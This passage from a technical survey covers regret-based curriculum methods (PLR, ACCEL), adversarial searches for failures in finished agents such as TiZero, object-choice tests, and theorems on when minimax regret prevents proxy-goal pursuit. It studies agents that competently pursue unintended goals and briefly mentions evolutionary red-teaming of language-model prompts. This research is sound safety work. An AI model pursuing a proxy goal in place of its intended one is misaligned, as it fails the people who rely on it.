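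Their remedy is to stop training on random levels. In Robust PLR, the agent still plays each new level, but the program uses that episode only to score the level. The agent updates its policy only when it replays a level from the buffer. The curator therefore selects every level the agent trains on, and the extra term in the bound disappears. The method discards half of the agent's experience when *p* is 0.5, yet the theory predicts a more robust agent.

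However, Robust PLR's guarantee, like PAIRED's, holds only at an equilibrium, and the method has no convergence proof like that of Monette and colleagues. The theorem also assumes that the curator can compare the true regret of every possible level, but in practice the curator compares estimates for the levels in its buffer.

### Two ways to estimate regret

PLR's original score is a poor estimate of regret because it also rises when the agent does worse than it predicted. Jiang, Dennis and their co-authors warn that it can favour policies with erratic results. They replaced it with two regret estimators. Positive value loss uses the same accumulated errors but counts only the positive ones:

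PVL = (1/*T*) Σ_t max( Σ_{k≥t} (γλ)^(k−t) δ_k , 0 )

Maximum Monte Carlo, or MaxMC, compares the agent's predictions with *R*max, the highest return it has ever achieved in that level:

MaxMC = (1/*T*) Σ_t ( *R*max − *V*(*s*_t) )

In environments that give rewards throughout an episode, they use only the prediction at the start, so the score is *R*max − *V*(*s*_0).

Suppose the best possible return in a level is 1, with no discounting and λ = 1. The agent succeeds in a quarter of its attempts and correctly predicts a return of 0.25 throughout, so its true regret is 0.75. After the agent's first success, MaxMC also gives 0.75. Positive value loss gives 0.75 after a successful episode and 0 after a failed one, so its average is about 0.19 and an estimate from a single episode is unreliable.

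If the agent has never succeeded and predicts 0, both estimators give 0, although the true regret is 1. Their only evidence that a level is solvable is the agent's own past results, so they miss a fault that the agent has never avoided. PAIRED, by contrast, misses a fault when the antagonist shares it.

The formulas also imply that positive value loss and MaxMC can miss failures caused by proxy goals. Suppose the agent from the background section that goes to the corner is in a maze where the cheese is somewhere else. If its predictions depend on the same proxy as its actions, it predicts a return of 1 as it approaches the corner and then gets 0. PLR's original score is 1, which marks the level as important. Positive value loss is 0, because nothing went better than predicted, and MaxMC is −1. Both of these estimators would rank the level at the bottom, although its true regret is the maximum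 possible.

An accidental success can correct this. If the agent that goes to the corner ever runs into the cheese, MaxMC records that success, and the level's score rises as the agent learns to predict a lower return. Policies in training act partly at random, so such accidents are likely in small mazes, but they may be very rare when reaching the intended goal takes a long series of deliberate actions. A designer who can compute the best possible return avoids the problem.

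Abdel Sadek and colleagues have since tested replay and editing methods against known proxy goals. *No Regrets* (Rutherford, Beukman and colleagues, 2024) reports that, for agents that simply lack skill, the two estimators track success rate more closely than they track regret. Other researchers have kept the buffer but changed how levels are scored. *PACE* (2026), for example, ranks levels by how much training on them changes the agent's policy.

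### The maze and racing results of 2021

Jiang and colleagues tested both kinds of PLR in mazes with up to 25 blocks and in the car-racing game from the previous section. They also tried a hybrid called REPAIRED, which adds level buffers to PAIRED. The test levels were eight types of maze and the 20 Formula 1 tracks, all new to the agents. The table shows average returns over ten training runs.

| Training method | Test mazes | F1 tracks |
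|---|---|---|
| Domain randomization | 0.4 | 341 |
| Minimax adversary | 0.0 | not tested |
| PAIRED | 0.2 | 19 |
| REPAIRED | 0.4 | 293 |
| PLR | 0.5 | 408 |
| Robust PLR | 0.6 | 534 |

On the race tracks, Robust PLR clearly beat ordinary PLR with half as many policy updates. In the mazes, the researchers also ran it for twice as many steps, so that both versions made the same number of updates, and its average rose to 0.7, a statistically significant lead. Replay also took less time than PAIRED. In the mazes, 250 million steps took about 100 hours with PLR, 160 with PAIRED and 40 with domain randomization.

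The experiments also cast doubt on the 2020 maze comparison. According to Jiang and colleagues, Dennis and colleagues had allowed PAIRED 50 blocks per maze but domain randomization only 25. When both methods had 50, PAIRED did worse. With 50 blocks and 500 million steps, domain randomization and all the replay methods solved almost all the test mazes. The number of blocks, which a designer chose, thus mattered more than whether mazes were sampled at random or found by a search.

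Still, PLR's success with 25 blocks shows that random generation can supply good training levels if a method like PLR selects among them. The mazes PLR selected had longer routes as training went on, although the generator never changed. The researchers suggest that regret may depend on only a few features of a maze, in which case random sampling would find high-regret levels fairly often despite the huge number of possible layouts.

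### ACCEL: editing the levels in the buffer

PLR cannot build on what it finds. If it stores a maze with a revealing corridor, it can replay that maze, but it has no way to lengthen the corridor. Parker-Holder, Jiang and colleagues (2022), in *Evolving Curricula with Regret-Based Environment Design*, added this ability. They called their method ACCEL, short for Adversarially Compounding Complexity by Editing Levels. It repeats the following cycle:

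1. **Sample.** In a minority of episodes, 20% in the maze experiments, the program generates a new level. The agent plays it without training, and the program stores the level if its score is high enough.
2. **Replay.** In the other episodes, the agent replays a level from the buffer and trains on it.
3. **Edit.** The program makes a few random changes to the level that the agent has just replayed.
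4. **Rescore.** The agent plays the edited level without training. The program updates the original level's score and stores the edited version if it scores high enough.

ACCEL can edit levels it has already edited, so small changes build up over many generations. It scores levels by positive value loss and trains the agent only on replayed levels, so it has the same minimax regret guarantee at equilibrium as Robust PLR.

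The designer decides what changes an edit can make. These changes and their probabilities form the edit distribution. In the mazes, each round made five changes, each of which could add or remove a block or move the goal. In a smaller grid with deadly lava, edits could only add or remove lava. For a simulated two-legged walker, eight numbers describe the terrain, such as the height of stumps and the width of pits. Each round made three edits, each raising or lowering one of these numbers by a fixed step.

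Editing works best if similar levels have similar regret, as the researchers assume. A few changes to a high-regret level should then often produce another high-regret level. The main version of the method started with very easy levels, such as empty rooms or almost flat ground.

### The maze and walking results of 2022

ACCEL's training mazes soon had more blocks and longer routes than those of the other methods. The researchers tested the maze agents on 12 mazes and the walking agents on six kinds of terrain. "Random start" means that ACCEL edited levels from the same generator that domain randomization used. The comparison uses the robust version of PLR.

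| Training method | Test mazes solved | Average return, walking |
|---|---|---|
| PAIRED | 39% | −3 |
| Minimax adversary | 5% | −6 |
| Domain randomization | 62% | 61 |
| Robust PLR | 71% | 103 |
| ACCEL, random start | 88% | 141 |
| ACCEL, easy start | 90% | 203 |

In the mazes, nearly all of the improvement over PLR came from editing, but in the walking task, starting with easy levels helped more than editing did. The researchers suggest that an agent that faces hard terrain too early may learn to stand still, because it loses 100 points for falling.

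It is still unclear how much the easy start matters. *Is It the Curriculum or Just the Easy Start?* (2026) compares UED methods on simulated four-legged robots. ACCEL matches or beats Robust PLR on every measure in one group of results, but neither method leads on every measure in another group.

Parker-Holder and colleagues also tested whether editing helps only because it examines more levels. They replaced each edited level with an extra random one and trained for half as long as in the main maze experiment. The average solve rate was 58%, compared with 79% for ACCEL, so the edits themselves were useful. They also trained a network to choose edits that would raise the score. Agents trained with this network's edits had a solve rate of 74%, no better than with random edits, which fits the earlier difficulties with training an adversary.

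ACCEL's agents also coped with mazes much larger than the 15-by-15 ones they had trained on. In 51-by-51 mazes, they reached the goal in 53% of attempts, compared with 25% for PLR agents. The successful agents roughly followed the left-hand wall, a reliable strategy in mazes whose walls are all connected. In 101-by-101 mazes, ACCEL's success rate fell to 8%, compared with 4% for PLR.

The researchers compared ACCEL's terrain with that of POET, which trains a population of specialized walkers. ACCEL trained one agent, using less than 0.5% as many steps as POET, and its buffer gradually filled with terrain in POET's most difficult category. But the agent solved only 12% of new levels from that category, compared with 1% for PLR.

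As in the PAIRED experiments, the agents had only one goal to pursue, so these results are evidence about skill alone.

### How far each search can reach

PLR can store only what its generator happens to produce. Suppose that a generator puts 50 blocks on different random squares of a 13 by 13 grid, and that a fault appears only if ten particular squares contain blocks. About one maze in 390,000 meets this condition. A run of 250 million steps, with at most 250 steps per episode, includes at least a million episodes. If half of them use new mazes, PLR would probably come across the fault at least once. If the fault needs 20 particular blocks, the chance per maze is about one in a trillion, and PLR would almost certainly never see it. (The odds improve if many different arrangements reveal the same fault.)

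ACCEL can build such a structure in stages if the partly finished versions score well enough to stay in the buffer. This may work for a winding corridor, since each extra turn makes the route a little harder. But if the fault appears only when the last block is in place, the earlier scores can't be used to guide the edits, which then have little advantage over random sampling.

One change, such as moving the cheese away from the corner, is enough to expose many proxy goals. Neither search needs a series of stages to find this change, but it must be able to make it. ACCEL's maze edits include moving the goal. In the lava grid, the program moves the goal only when a new lava tile lands on it, and then places it at random. The search for failures related to goal position is therefore much weaker in the lava grid than in the mazes, even with an identical score and buffer. Abdel Sadek and colleagues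 later compared several edit distributions for this reason.

Editing can also narrow the search. In the lava grid, Parker-Holder and colleagues traced the highest-scoring levels back to their ancestors. With a small buffer and no new random levels, a large share of these levels came from just ten ancestors. A larger buffer that received new levels in 10% of episodes was more varied, and the agent trained with it did better in tests. Without new levels, editing may keep producing variations of one difficulty and miss others.

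Like PAIRED, both methods search only the level space, and Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that choosing the free parameters well can be difficult.

### Reading the buffer as a record of failures

At the end of training, the buffer contains thousands of levels, each with a score and the time the agent last played it. Many of these entries may not be agent failures, although the buffer looks like a ready-made list of them.

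Some high scores will be out of date, because the agent trained on these levels and may have learned to solve them since it last played them. Other levels have high scores because the agent solves them only some of the time. Levels it has always failed may be missing from the buffer, since both estimators can give them a score of zero. The buffer is therefore a better guide to what the agent was learning than to what it cannot do.

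The buffer may also fill with shortfalls that no training can remove. Beukman and colleagues ran Robust PLR with exact regret as the score, in a level space that included mazes where the agent was blindfolded, and training went almost entirely to those mazes. Someone reading that buffer would find many failures with one obvious cause and very little about how the agent behaves when it can see.

A more reliable procedure is to freeze the finished agent and run it several times in each stored level. This gives up-to-date success rates and recordings of the agent's behavior, neither of which the buffer contains. A person can then discard the levels that the agent now solves, check whether the others are solvable, and group near-copies so that the same fault is not counted repeatedly. The recordings also help to distinguish failures caused by a wrong goal from those caused by a missing skill,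 which the scores alone cannot do.

ACCEL could make it easier to identify which feature of a level causes an agent to fail, because an edited level differs from its parent by only a few known changes. If a frozen agent solves the parent and fails the edited version, one of those changes, or a combination, must have caused the failure. A person or a program could then undo the changes one at a time to see which mattered. Parker-Holder and colleagues followed one maze through 63 generations and tested agents from four stages of training on it. All four could solve generation 27, but by generation 63 only the two most experienced agents still got a high return. They used the family tree to show how difficulty grew, but the same records could help someone find the exact edit at which an agent began to fail.

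## Testing finished agents: worst-case mazes, football line-ups and object choices

PAIRED, PLR and ACCEL search for levels while the agent is still learning, so the levels they find soon go out of date. A search can also begin after training has ended. The agent's policy is then fixed, so it will keep failing the levels that the search finds. These levels don't have to be useful for training, since their only purpose is to expose faults.

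Researchers have run such searches on agents that navigate 3D mazes and on a team that plays simulated football. In another study, researchers gave trained agents a choice between two objects and recorded which one they went to, rather than looking for failures.

### Simple mazes that defeat good navigators

In *Uncovering Surprising Behaviors in Reinforcement Learning via Worst-Case Analysis*, Ruderman, Everett and colleagues studied agents that navigate program-generated mazes from a first-person view. Agents had recently matched human performance on this task, on average. The researchers wanted to know whether biases in the usual distribution of mazes could let a good average hide mazes in which the agents always failed. They searched for the maze structures that agents handled worst. Some of the mazes they found had surprisingly simple layouts, yet the agents could not reach the goal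 at all.

Kohli, Dvijotham and colleagues (2019), in *Identifying and eliminating bugs in learned predictive models*, describe two kinds of search that their group at the AI company DeepMind developed for testing finished agents. The first looks directly for situations with the lowest expected reward. It needs only the agent's results, not the internal workings of its network. The second trains a separate model on the agent's past attempts to predict which situations are most likely to make it fail, then concentrates testing on those. Uesato (2019), in *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, reports that adversarial searches found catastrophic failures in a simulated humanoid and in simulated driving within minutes to hours, while standard evaluation took days.

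Random testing is slow because the worst levels are rare. If one maze in 100,000 reliably defeats an agent, a tester must sample about 300,000 random mazes for a 95% chance of finding one. Kohli and colleagues report that, in the maze task, random sampling almost never produced a maze with a high probability of failure. A tester who relied on it would have concluded that the agents were safe.

The researchers could also remove many of the walls from the mazes they had found, and the agents still usually failed. Removing a wall cannot block a route, so a solvable maze stays solvable, and if the agent still fails without a wall, that wall was not needed for the failure. Programmers similarly cut down an input that crashes their software until only the essential part is left. Removing walls helps with one of the four jobs in the probe step, identifying the feature responsible for the failure.

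Ruderman and colleagues found that the failures carried over to other agents, including some with significantly different network architectures. This suggests that something the agents shared, such as their training mazes, caused the failures, rather than an accident of one training run. It also means testers can reuse mazes where one agent failed to check the next.

PAIRED would miss failures that both of its agents share. A search for mazes where the agent earns low reward can find them, as long as unsolvable mazes are excluded.

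These results are mainly evidence about skill. An agent that cannot find the goal in a simple maze probably navigates badly in some unusual conditions. But a failure rate alone cannot rule out that the agent was navigating well towards something else.

### Searching for the weaknesses of a football team

In *Multi-Agent Diagnostics for Robustness via Illuminated Diversity*, Samvelyan, Paglieri and colleagues (2024) introduced MADRID, a method that uses regret to search for faults in a finished agent. They tested it on TiZero, which plays Google Research Football, a simulation of 11-a-side football. TiZero controls a team's ten outfield players, each acting on its own observations, while the game's software controls the goalkeeper. TiZero had trained for 45 days on a large distributed computing system, mostly by playing against itself, and it beat earlier methods by a wide margin.

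A level in MADRID is a line-up, meaning the starting positions of the 20 outfield players and the ball. Each position has two coordinates, so a level has 42 free parameters. Play ends when either side scores or after 128 steps, compared with 3,000 steps in a full match.

Nobody knows the best possible way to play from a given line-up, so the researchers compared TiZero with 51 reference policies. Of these, 48 were copies of TiZero saved at different points in its training. The other three were the easy, medium and hard bots that come with the game. For each line-up, the program plays two short matches. In one, a reference policy controls the first team and TiZero controls the second. In the other, TiZero controls both. The first team gets a return of 1 if it scores, −1 if it concedes and 0 if there is no goal. The estimate is the difference between the first team's two returns:

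estimated regret = *V*(reference, TiZero) − *V*(TiZero, TiZero)

The table shows some of the possible results, always from the first team's point of view.

| Reference policy in charge | TiZero in charge | Estimated regret |
|---|---|---|
| Scores | Scores | 0 |
| Scores | No goal | 1 |
| No goal | Concedes | 1 |
| Scores | Concedes | 2 |

The reference policies do not have to be good overall. No policy can do better against TiZero than the best possible one, so the expected difference cannot exceed the true regret. If a weak bot reliably scores from a position where TiZero does not, TiZero has a fault there. A difference of zero proves much less, because the reference policy may share the fault.

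Using 51 reference policies makes a shared blind spot less likely than using PAIRED's single antagonist, but 48 of the 51 are copies of TiZero saved during its training. If that training taught every copy the same bad habit, or a proxy goal that TiZero acquired early and kept, only comparison with the three bots could reveal it.

### An archive that keeps the search varied

A search that keeps only the highest-scoring levels may end up with many versions of one fault, as ACCEL's small buffer did in the lava grid. MADRID avoids this with an archive. The researchers divided the pitch into 160 cells and kept a separate set of cells for each reference policy, which makes 160 × 51 = 8,160 places. Each place holds one level, the one with the highest estimated regret so far for that ball position and that reference policy. The program fills part of the archive with random line-ups and then repeats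 a cycle much like ACCEL's, except that the agent never learns:

1. **Select.** The program picks a stored level, together with its reference policy.
2. **Mutate.** It shifts the players and the ball by small random amounts.
3. **Rescore.** It estimates TiZero's regret on the new line-up, averaging over four repetitions because the game is partly random.
4. **Store.** It finds the cell for the ball's new position. If the cell is empty or holds a level with lower regret, the new level goes in.

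A level competes only with others that have the ball in the same part of the pitch and the same reference policy. A level that exposes a large mistake in front of one goal therefore cannot replace one that exposes a smaller mistake in midfield. This design comes from MAP-Elites, an evolutionary algorithm from a family of methods that look for many different good solutions instead of a single best one.

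The experimenter chooses which features to divide the archive by. Samvelyan and colleagues chose the ball's position because it separates attacking situations from defensive ones. The archive does not preserve variety in other features, so the same offside mistake could fill dozens of cells. Someone looking for proxy goals could instead divide the archive by the suspected feature, such as the cheese's position in a maze.

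The researchers ran 5,000 iterations of the search with three random seeds, and each run took about 8.5 days on one graphics processor. They compared MADRID with two simpler searches. The first sampled random line-ups and kept no archive. Its average regret was slightly below zero because TiZero was stronger than the reference policies on random line-ups. The second kept the archive but filled it with new random line-ups instead of mutated ones. It did about as well as MADRID at first and then fell behind. Parker-Holder and colleagues had found the same with ACCEL, where editing stored levels helped more than adding random ones.

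### How often weaker policies did better

In around 90% of the levels that MADRID found, a nominally weaker reference policy did better than TiZero. About 70% of the time, the reference policy scored against TiZero within the 128 steps, and most of the remaining matches ended without a goal. A reference policy can do better without scoring by not conceding a goal that TiZero would have conceded.

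These percentages apply only to levels that a search selected for high regret. In ordinary play, TiZero is the stronger side. By the end of the search, high-regret levels had spread across the whole pitch, though regret tended to be highest when the ball was close to the goal that the reference policy was attacking. Copies of TiZero from late in its training exposed more severe faults than early copies did, and the three bots were about as useful as copies from the middle of training.

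Some of the stored regret estimates may be partly due to luck. Suppose the reference policy and TiZero are equally good on one line-up, and each scores in half of its matches as the first team, with no goal in the others. The true difference is zero, but in four repetitions there is a 1 in 256 chance that the reference policy scores every time and TiZero never does, which gives an estimated regret of 1. A run that evaluates thousands of line-ups will produce some flukes like this, and each stays stored until a line-up with a higher estimate replaces it in the same cell. PLR corrects such errors over time by re-estimating regret when it replays levels. With a finished agent, the tester can replay the stored levels many more times and discard those whose regret disappears.

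A high-regret line-up may also never occur in a real match. Random placement can easily put an attacker far behind the defence or leave half a team on the wrong side of the pitch. TiZero's mistakes in such line-ups are real, but their importance depends on how often similar positions arise in play.

### Lack of skill or a wrong goal in football

The researchers examined the levels with the highest regret and described eleven faults in TiZero's play. Seven look like capability failures, because a team that wanted to win would do the same kind of thing but better. TiZero's players shoot from narrow angles, shoot while sprinting, and hesitate in front of goal until an opponent takes the ball. They leave gaps in defence and fail to go for balls they could reach first. One player sprints back and forth with the ball to no purpose. TiZero's defenders also struggle against slow opponents. They always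 sprint, and they try to block an attacker's path instead of tackling, so a slow attacker can get past three of them and score.

The other four could be either kind of failure. For each, one can think of a proxy goal that would produce the same behaviour and a line-up that would help separate the two explanations.

| Fault | As a lack of skill | As a possible proxy goal | Line-up that could separate them |
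|---|---|---|---|
| Passes to a teammate who is clearly offside | Does not recognise offside positions | Get the ball as far forward as possible | Both teammates onside, with the one further forward in a worse place to score |
| Shoots into its own goal | Loses track of which way to play | Shoot at the nearer goal | The same situation at several distances from each goal |
| Keeps the ball when a teammate is better placed | Cannot judge or make the pass | Score personally | An easy pass to a teammate facing an open goal |
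| Whole team runs the wrong way, leaving one attacker alone | Misjudges where play is heading | Return to a familiar formation | The same players with the ball in different places |

Samvelyan and colleagues did not run tests of this kind. They interpret the offside passes as a poor understanding of the rules, which is plausible, but the regret score and the recordings fit both explanations. An own goal counts as goal misgeneralization only if the player would reliably and competently shoot at its own goal in similar positions. A few bad shots from unusual line-ups do not establish that, even if they look like skilful play that helps the other side.

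TiZero's developers used reward shaping, which adds rewards for intermediate achievements to the reward for the real aim. A player that pursues one of those achievements at the expense of winning may therefore be doing what its reward encouraged. That would be a fault in the reward function rather than goal misgeneralization. To tell the two apart, a tester needs to know what the developers rewarded as well as how the agent behaves.

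The regret score does not show which of TiZero's two teams made the mistake. In the match against a slow attacker, the reference policy controls the first team and scores, while TiZero's first team does not score from the same line-up. The formula treats this as a weakness in TiZero's attack, but the researchers describe a fault in the defence of the other team, which TiZero also controls. People identified that fault by watching the players.

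Samvelyan and colleagues leave fine-tuning TiZero on the levels they found to future work, so their results do not show whether such training would remove the faults. The general approach has also been used beyond games. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (Samvelyan, 2024), a doctoral thesis that includes MADRID, describes an evolutionary search for prompts that lead language models to produce undesirable outputs. This search helped to test and improve the safety of Meta's Llama 3 models.

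### Offering an agent two objects

A more direct way to learn what an agent pursues is to offer it several things and see which it takes. Langosco and colleagues, for example, gave an agent trained on a yellow line a choice between a yellow gem and a red line. *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* extends the idea to 298 agents and 276 pairs of objects.

The agents learned in mazes on an 8 by 8 grid, where each square was a wall with a probability of 0.2. The program discarded any maze with an open square that the agent could not reach. The agent saw the whole maze as a colour image. It received a reward of 1 for reaching the goal object and −0.1 for every other step, and each episode lasted at most 200 steps. The goal was one of 12 objects, which combined three colours (black, red and blue) with four shapes (cross, diamond, plus and ring). Some agents trained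 on a single goal, while others trained on one goal for 3 million steps and then on a second for another 3 million. In some training runs, the maze also contained a distractor, an object that did not affect the reward.

For the tests, the researchers added a fourth colour, green, and two more shapes, a circle and a hollow diamond. This made 24 objects, or 276 possible pairs. Each agent played 100 episodes with each pair, for a total of about 8.2 million episodes across all agents. The researchers recorded how often each agent reached each object first and how often it reached neither.

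Nothing in the training required the agents to behave consistently in these tests. An agent that had only ever looked for a red cross might have responded to a blue ring and a green circle at random, or it might have preferred A to B, B to C, and C to A. To find out, the researchers fitted a separate ranking to each agent. They used the Elo system, which chess organisations use to rate players. Every object gets a score *V*, and the probability that the agent chooses object A over object B depends only on the difference between their scores:

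*P*(A over B) = 1 / (1 + 10^(−(*V*_A − *V*_B)/400))

If A leads B by 100 points, the agent should choose A over B 64% of the time. If B also leads C by 100 points, then A leads C by 200, and the agent should choose A over C 76% of the time. The model therefore predicts how often the agent will choose A over C even if the agent has never faced that pair.

The researchers fitted the scores to three quarters of each agent's pairs and used them to predict its choices in the remaining quarter. They repeated this until every pair had been held out. In an average of 89.7% of the held-out pairs, the ranking correctly predicted which object the agent would choose more often, compared with 50% for guessing. This excludes near-ties, where the agent's rates of choosing the two objects differed by less than 10 percentage points.

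So these agents had fairly stable preferences among objects they had never trained on. An agent without a list of things it wanted would also rank objects consistently if it responded more strongly to those that looked more like its training goal. Whether an agent has such a list may not matter for predicting its behaviour.

The researchers recorded "neither" as a third outcome, treated it as another competitor in the ranking, and set its score to zero. Most objects scored below zero on average, which means the agents typically did not pursue them. An agent that ignores both objects and wanders until time runs out has not competently pursued a wrong goal, so a test that counted every episode as a choice of one object or the other would exaggerate how goal-directed the agents are.

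### Shape, colour and the order of training

Shape generally influenced the agents' choices more than colour did. An agent trained on a red cross strongly preferred other crosses to other red objects. But this was not a universal rule, because an agent trained on a red diamond strongly preferred red objects and had only a weak preference for diamonds. The researchers later fitted a model to all the agents, which gives each feature a number for how strongly it drives generalization. For the features that appeared in training goals, these were:

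| Feature | Fitted strength |
|---|---|
| Cross | 8.9 |
| Ring | 6.1 |
| Plus | 6.1 |
| Blue | 4.8 |
| Red | 4.5 |
| Diamond | 3.5 |
| Black | 1.6 |

The low value for black makes sense because the maze walls were also black. The preference for shape agrees with earlier work on convolutional neural networks, the image-processing networks that these agents used. Yet the agent that Langosco and colleagues tested mostly followed colour. The two studies suggest that the outcome depends on the particular shapes and colours and on how the environment displays them. A designer cannot assume, without testing, that an agent will follow shape or colour in a new environment.

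Earlier training also affected an agent's preferences. An agent that trained first on a blue diamond and then on a red cross still strongly preferred blue objects and diamonds, although neither feature earned any reward in the second stage. If the two goals shared a feature, the second stage strengthened the agent's preference for that feature, but the agent learned a weaker preference for the new one. For example, an agent that had already learned to pursue a different red object and then trained on a red cross came to value red more, but it valued crosses much less than an agent trained only on the red cross. Both agents could do well in the second stage, so only a test that separated colour from shape would reveal the difference.

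Anyone who probes an agent by looking at its latest training levels may miss a proxy goal that came from an earlier stage, because the final stage's levels may contain no hint of it.

### Predicting choices from training

The same study tries to predict an agent's choices from its training history alone. The model describes an agent by ten numbers, as many as there are features, and simulates how training on each goal changes them. In the simplest case, the agent starts with no preferences and trains on one goal *g*, with no distractor. The value of another object *o*, relative to the value of the goal, is then

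value(*o*) / value(*g*) = (φ_o · *K* φ_g) / (φ_g · *K* φ_g)

The vector φ_o has a 1 for the object's colour, a 1 for its shape and 0 everywhere else. The diagonal of the matrix *K* contains the feature strengths from the table above. The other entries represent how much training on one feature affects the agent's response to another.

For an agent trained on a red cross, the fitted numbers give a denominator of 4.5 + 8.9 − 0.8 = 12.6, where the −0.8 reflects a slight interference between red and cross. The numerator is about 7.9 for a blue cross and 3.7 for a red diamond, so their relative values are 0.63 and 0.29. The model therefore predicts that this agent will prefer the blue cross, which has the same shape as its goal, to the red diamond, which has the same colour.

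The complete model has 57 fitted parameters, which all 298 agents share. Excluding episodes in which the agent reached neither object, the model correctly identified the preferred object in 79% of clear cases. The rankings were more accurate, at 89.7%, but they used the agent's own choices in other pairs. The model's overall fit was almost as good for agents whose training histories the researchers had left out of the fitting. It was worse, though still much better than chance, when they fitted the model only to agents with one training stage and applied it to agents with two.

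A tester could use predictions like these to choose which pairs of objects to try first, but they come from a narrow setting. All the agents used one network design and one learning algorithm in one type of maze, with a single training run for each training history, apart from variations in the goals. The model also assumes that an object's value is the sum of the values of its colour and its shape, and goals in other environments may not be sums of separate features.

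### Where an agent loses and what it pursues

The football search and the object test start from different questions and need different inputs from the experimenter. For the football search, MADRID needs the intended reward function, a set of free parameters and some policies for comparison. The experimenter does not have to guess what goal TiZero is pursuing or what might be wrong with it. The search finds line-ups where TiZero does worse than a comparison policy, but it does not identify the reasons.

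The object test can be run without a reward function, since neither object has to be the right one, but it does need a list of candidate objects. The researchers had to decide beforehand that colour and shape were the features of interest, and then build objects that combined them in new ways. They also had to make both objects reachable and the mazes easy enough that a lack of skill would not decide the outcome. A longer list would take much more testing, because doubling the number of objects from 24 to 48 would raise the number of pairs from 276 to 1,128.

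The results can be misleading if the list of candidate goals omits the one the agent actually has. In a maze with two objects in random places, the agent from the mouse example that goes to the corner would reach either object only by accident. Its choices would look almost random, or it would usually reach neither object, and the experimenter might conclude that it had no goal. The test would work only if the corner were one of the options. A search for high regret avoids this problem if its estimate of the best possible return is accurate.

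The object test can, however, distinguish between two agents that lose in the same levels for different reasons, such as the corner-goer and the poor navigator. An experimenter could put each agent in an almost empty grid, with the cheese a few steps away in one direction and the corner a few steps away in the other. The poor navigator can manage such a short route, so it takes the cheese, while the corner-goer goes to the corner. This test needs an easy level, but a search for high regret may well return complicated ones.

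An experimenter could therefore use the methods one after another. A search would first find levels in which the agent loses. Removing walls or other details, as in the 3D mazes, would reduce each level to the simplest form in which the agent still fails. The experimenter could then build a level in which the agent must choose between the intended goal and whatever else it might be heading for. A program can search and do much of the simplifying, but a person has to look at the simplified level and think of the rival goals.

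## Why minimax regret rules out pursuing a proxy goal, and under which assumptions

The searches in the previous sections mostly exposed missing skills, and their results do not show whether they would also expose a wrong goal. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that an agent can come very close to the best average return in training and still lose a lot of return afterwards by pursuing a proxy goal, whereas an agent that comes equally close to minimax regret cannot. Both proofs take only a few lines, so the results' practical value depends mainly on whether their assumptions hold.

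### Levels in which two goals come apart

The theory applies two reward functions to the same levels, one for the intended goal and one for a proxy goal. The agent trains only on the intended reward, and the theory uses the proxy reward to classify levels.

A level is non-distinguishing if every policy that is optimal for the proxy goal is also optimal for the intended goal. Training in such a level never penalizes an agent for pursuing the proxy goal optimally. A level is *C*-distinguishing if at least one policy that is optimal for the proxy goal falls more than *C* short of the best possible return for the intended goal. If *C* is 0, every level belongs to one class or the other. If *C* is larger, there can be levels in between, where some policies that are optimal for the proxy goal fall short of the best return for the intended goal, but none by more than *C*.

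In the mouse's mazes, where the proxy goal is to reach the top left corner, the definitions give these results:

| Maze | Class | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Cheese in the corner | Non-distinguishing | The shortest route to the corner is also the shortest route to the cheese |
| Cheese elsewhere, mouse can reach both | Distinguishing | The mouse can go to the corner and stay there |
| Cheese elsewhere, mouse can reach only the cheese | Distinguishing | Every policy is equally good for the proxy goal, including one that avoids the cheese |
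| Mouse cannot reach the cheese | Non-distinguishing | Every policy scores 0, so every policy is optimal |

In the third kind of maze, an agent with the proxy goal might still pick up the cheese, since that goal does not rule it out. An agent with the proxy goal can therefore fail on a distinguishing level, but will not necessarily do so.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues then describe a change in how common these levels are. In training, a share α of levels is *C*-distinguishing and the rest are non-distinguishing. In deployment, the share rises to β. The risk is greatest when α is close to 0 and β is close to 1. In the original CoinRun experiment, α was 0.

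### Why a high average return is not enough

Training never finds the best policy exactly. The theory therefore assumes that ordinary training may produce any policy whose average return is within a tolerance ε of the best possible. Returns range from 0 to 1.

By Theorem 1, if α is no larger than ε, at least one policy within the tolerance pursues the proxy goal optimally in deployment. That policy's average return for the intended goal is more than β*C* below the best possible.

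The proof builds this policy level by level. In each *C*-distinguishing level, the policy matches one that is optimal for the proxy goal but falls more than *C* short on the intended goal. The definition guarantees that one exists. In every other level, it matches any policy that is optimal for the proxy goal. These choices can't conflict, because the agent can see which level it is in.

In training, the policy loses nothing in the non-distinguishing levels and at most 1 in each of the others. Its average loss is therefore at most α, which is within the tolerance. In deployment, it loses more than *C* in a share β of the levels, so its average loss exceeds β*C*.

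Suppose that α = 0.01, ε = 0.02, β = 0.95 and *C* = 0.8. An agent that follows the proxy goal loses at most 0.01 × 1 = 0.01 of return in training, which is half the tolerance ε. In deployment it loses more than 0.95 × 0.8 = 0.76, out of a maximum return of 1.

The theorem proves that such a policy exists, but not that training will find it. A policy that pursues the intended goal everywhere is also within the tolerance. Which one training finds depends on what the network learns most easily, and the theory does not model this. The theorem is therefore consistent with the CoinRun result, where randomizing the coin's position in 2% of levels greatly reduced the failure.

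Training to a smaller tolerance ε helps, but a policy that sometimes pursues the proxy goal can still qualify even when α > ε. With a tolerance of 0.005, the policy in the example no longer qualifies, because it loses more than 0.01 × 0.8 = 0.008 in training. But a policy that follows the proxy goal in only half of the distinguishing training levels loses at most 0.005, so it still qualifies. Such a policy could send the mouse to the cheese when the cheese is nearby and to the corner otherwise. If the cheese is usually far away in deployment, the mouse will still fail most of the time.

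### Why low regret in every level is enough

Theorem 2 instead applies the tolerance to the agent's largest regret. The adversary may choose any distribution over the level space, and the theorem considers the agent's average regret on the distribution that is worst for the agent. Since an average cannot exceed the largest number in it, this equals the agent's regret in its worst single level.

If the agent's maximum regret is within ε of the smallest value any policy can achieve, its average return is within ε of the best possible on every distribution over the level space, including the deployment distribution.

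The proof first shows that the smallest achievable value is 0. An agent that can see which level it is in can follow the best policy for that level, so some policy has no regret anywhere. A policy within ε of this has a regret of at most ε in every level, which gives

average regret in deployment ≤ largest regret in any level ≤ 0 + ε

Average regret also equals the best average return that a single policy can achieve minus the agent's average return, again because one policy can be optimal in every level at once.

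With the numbers above, an agent within 0.02 of minimax regret loses at most 0.02 in deployment. The policy from Theorem 1 is far outside that margin, because its regret is above 0.8 in every distinguishing level. The argument does not depend on the training share α, because one distinguishing level is enough to rule the policy out, however rare that level is.

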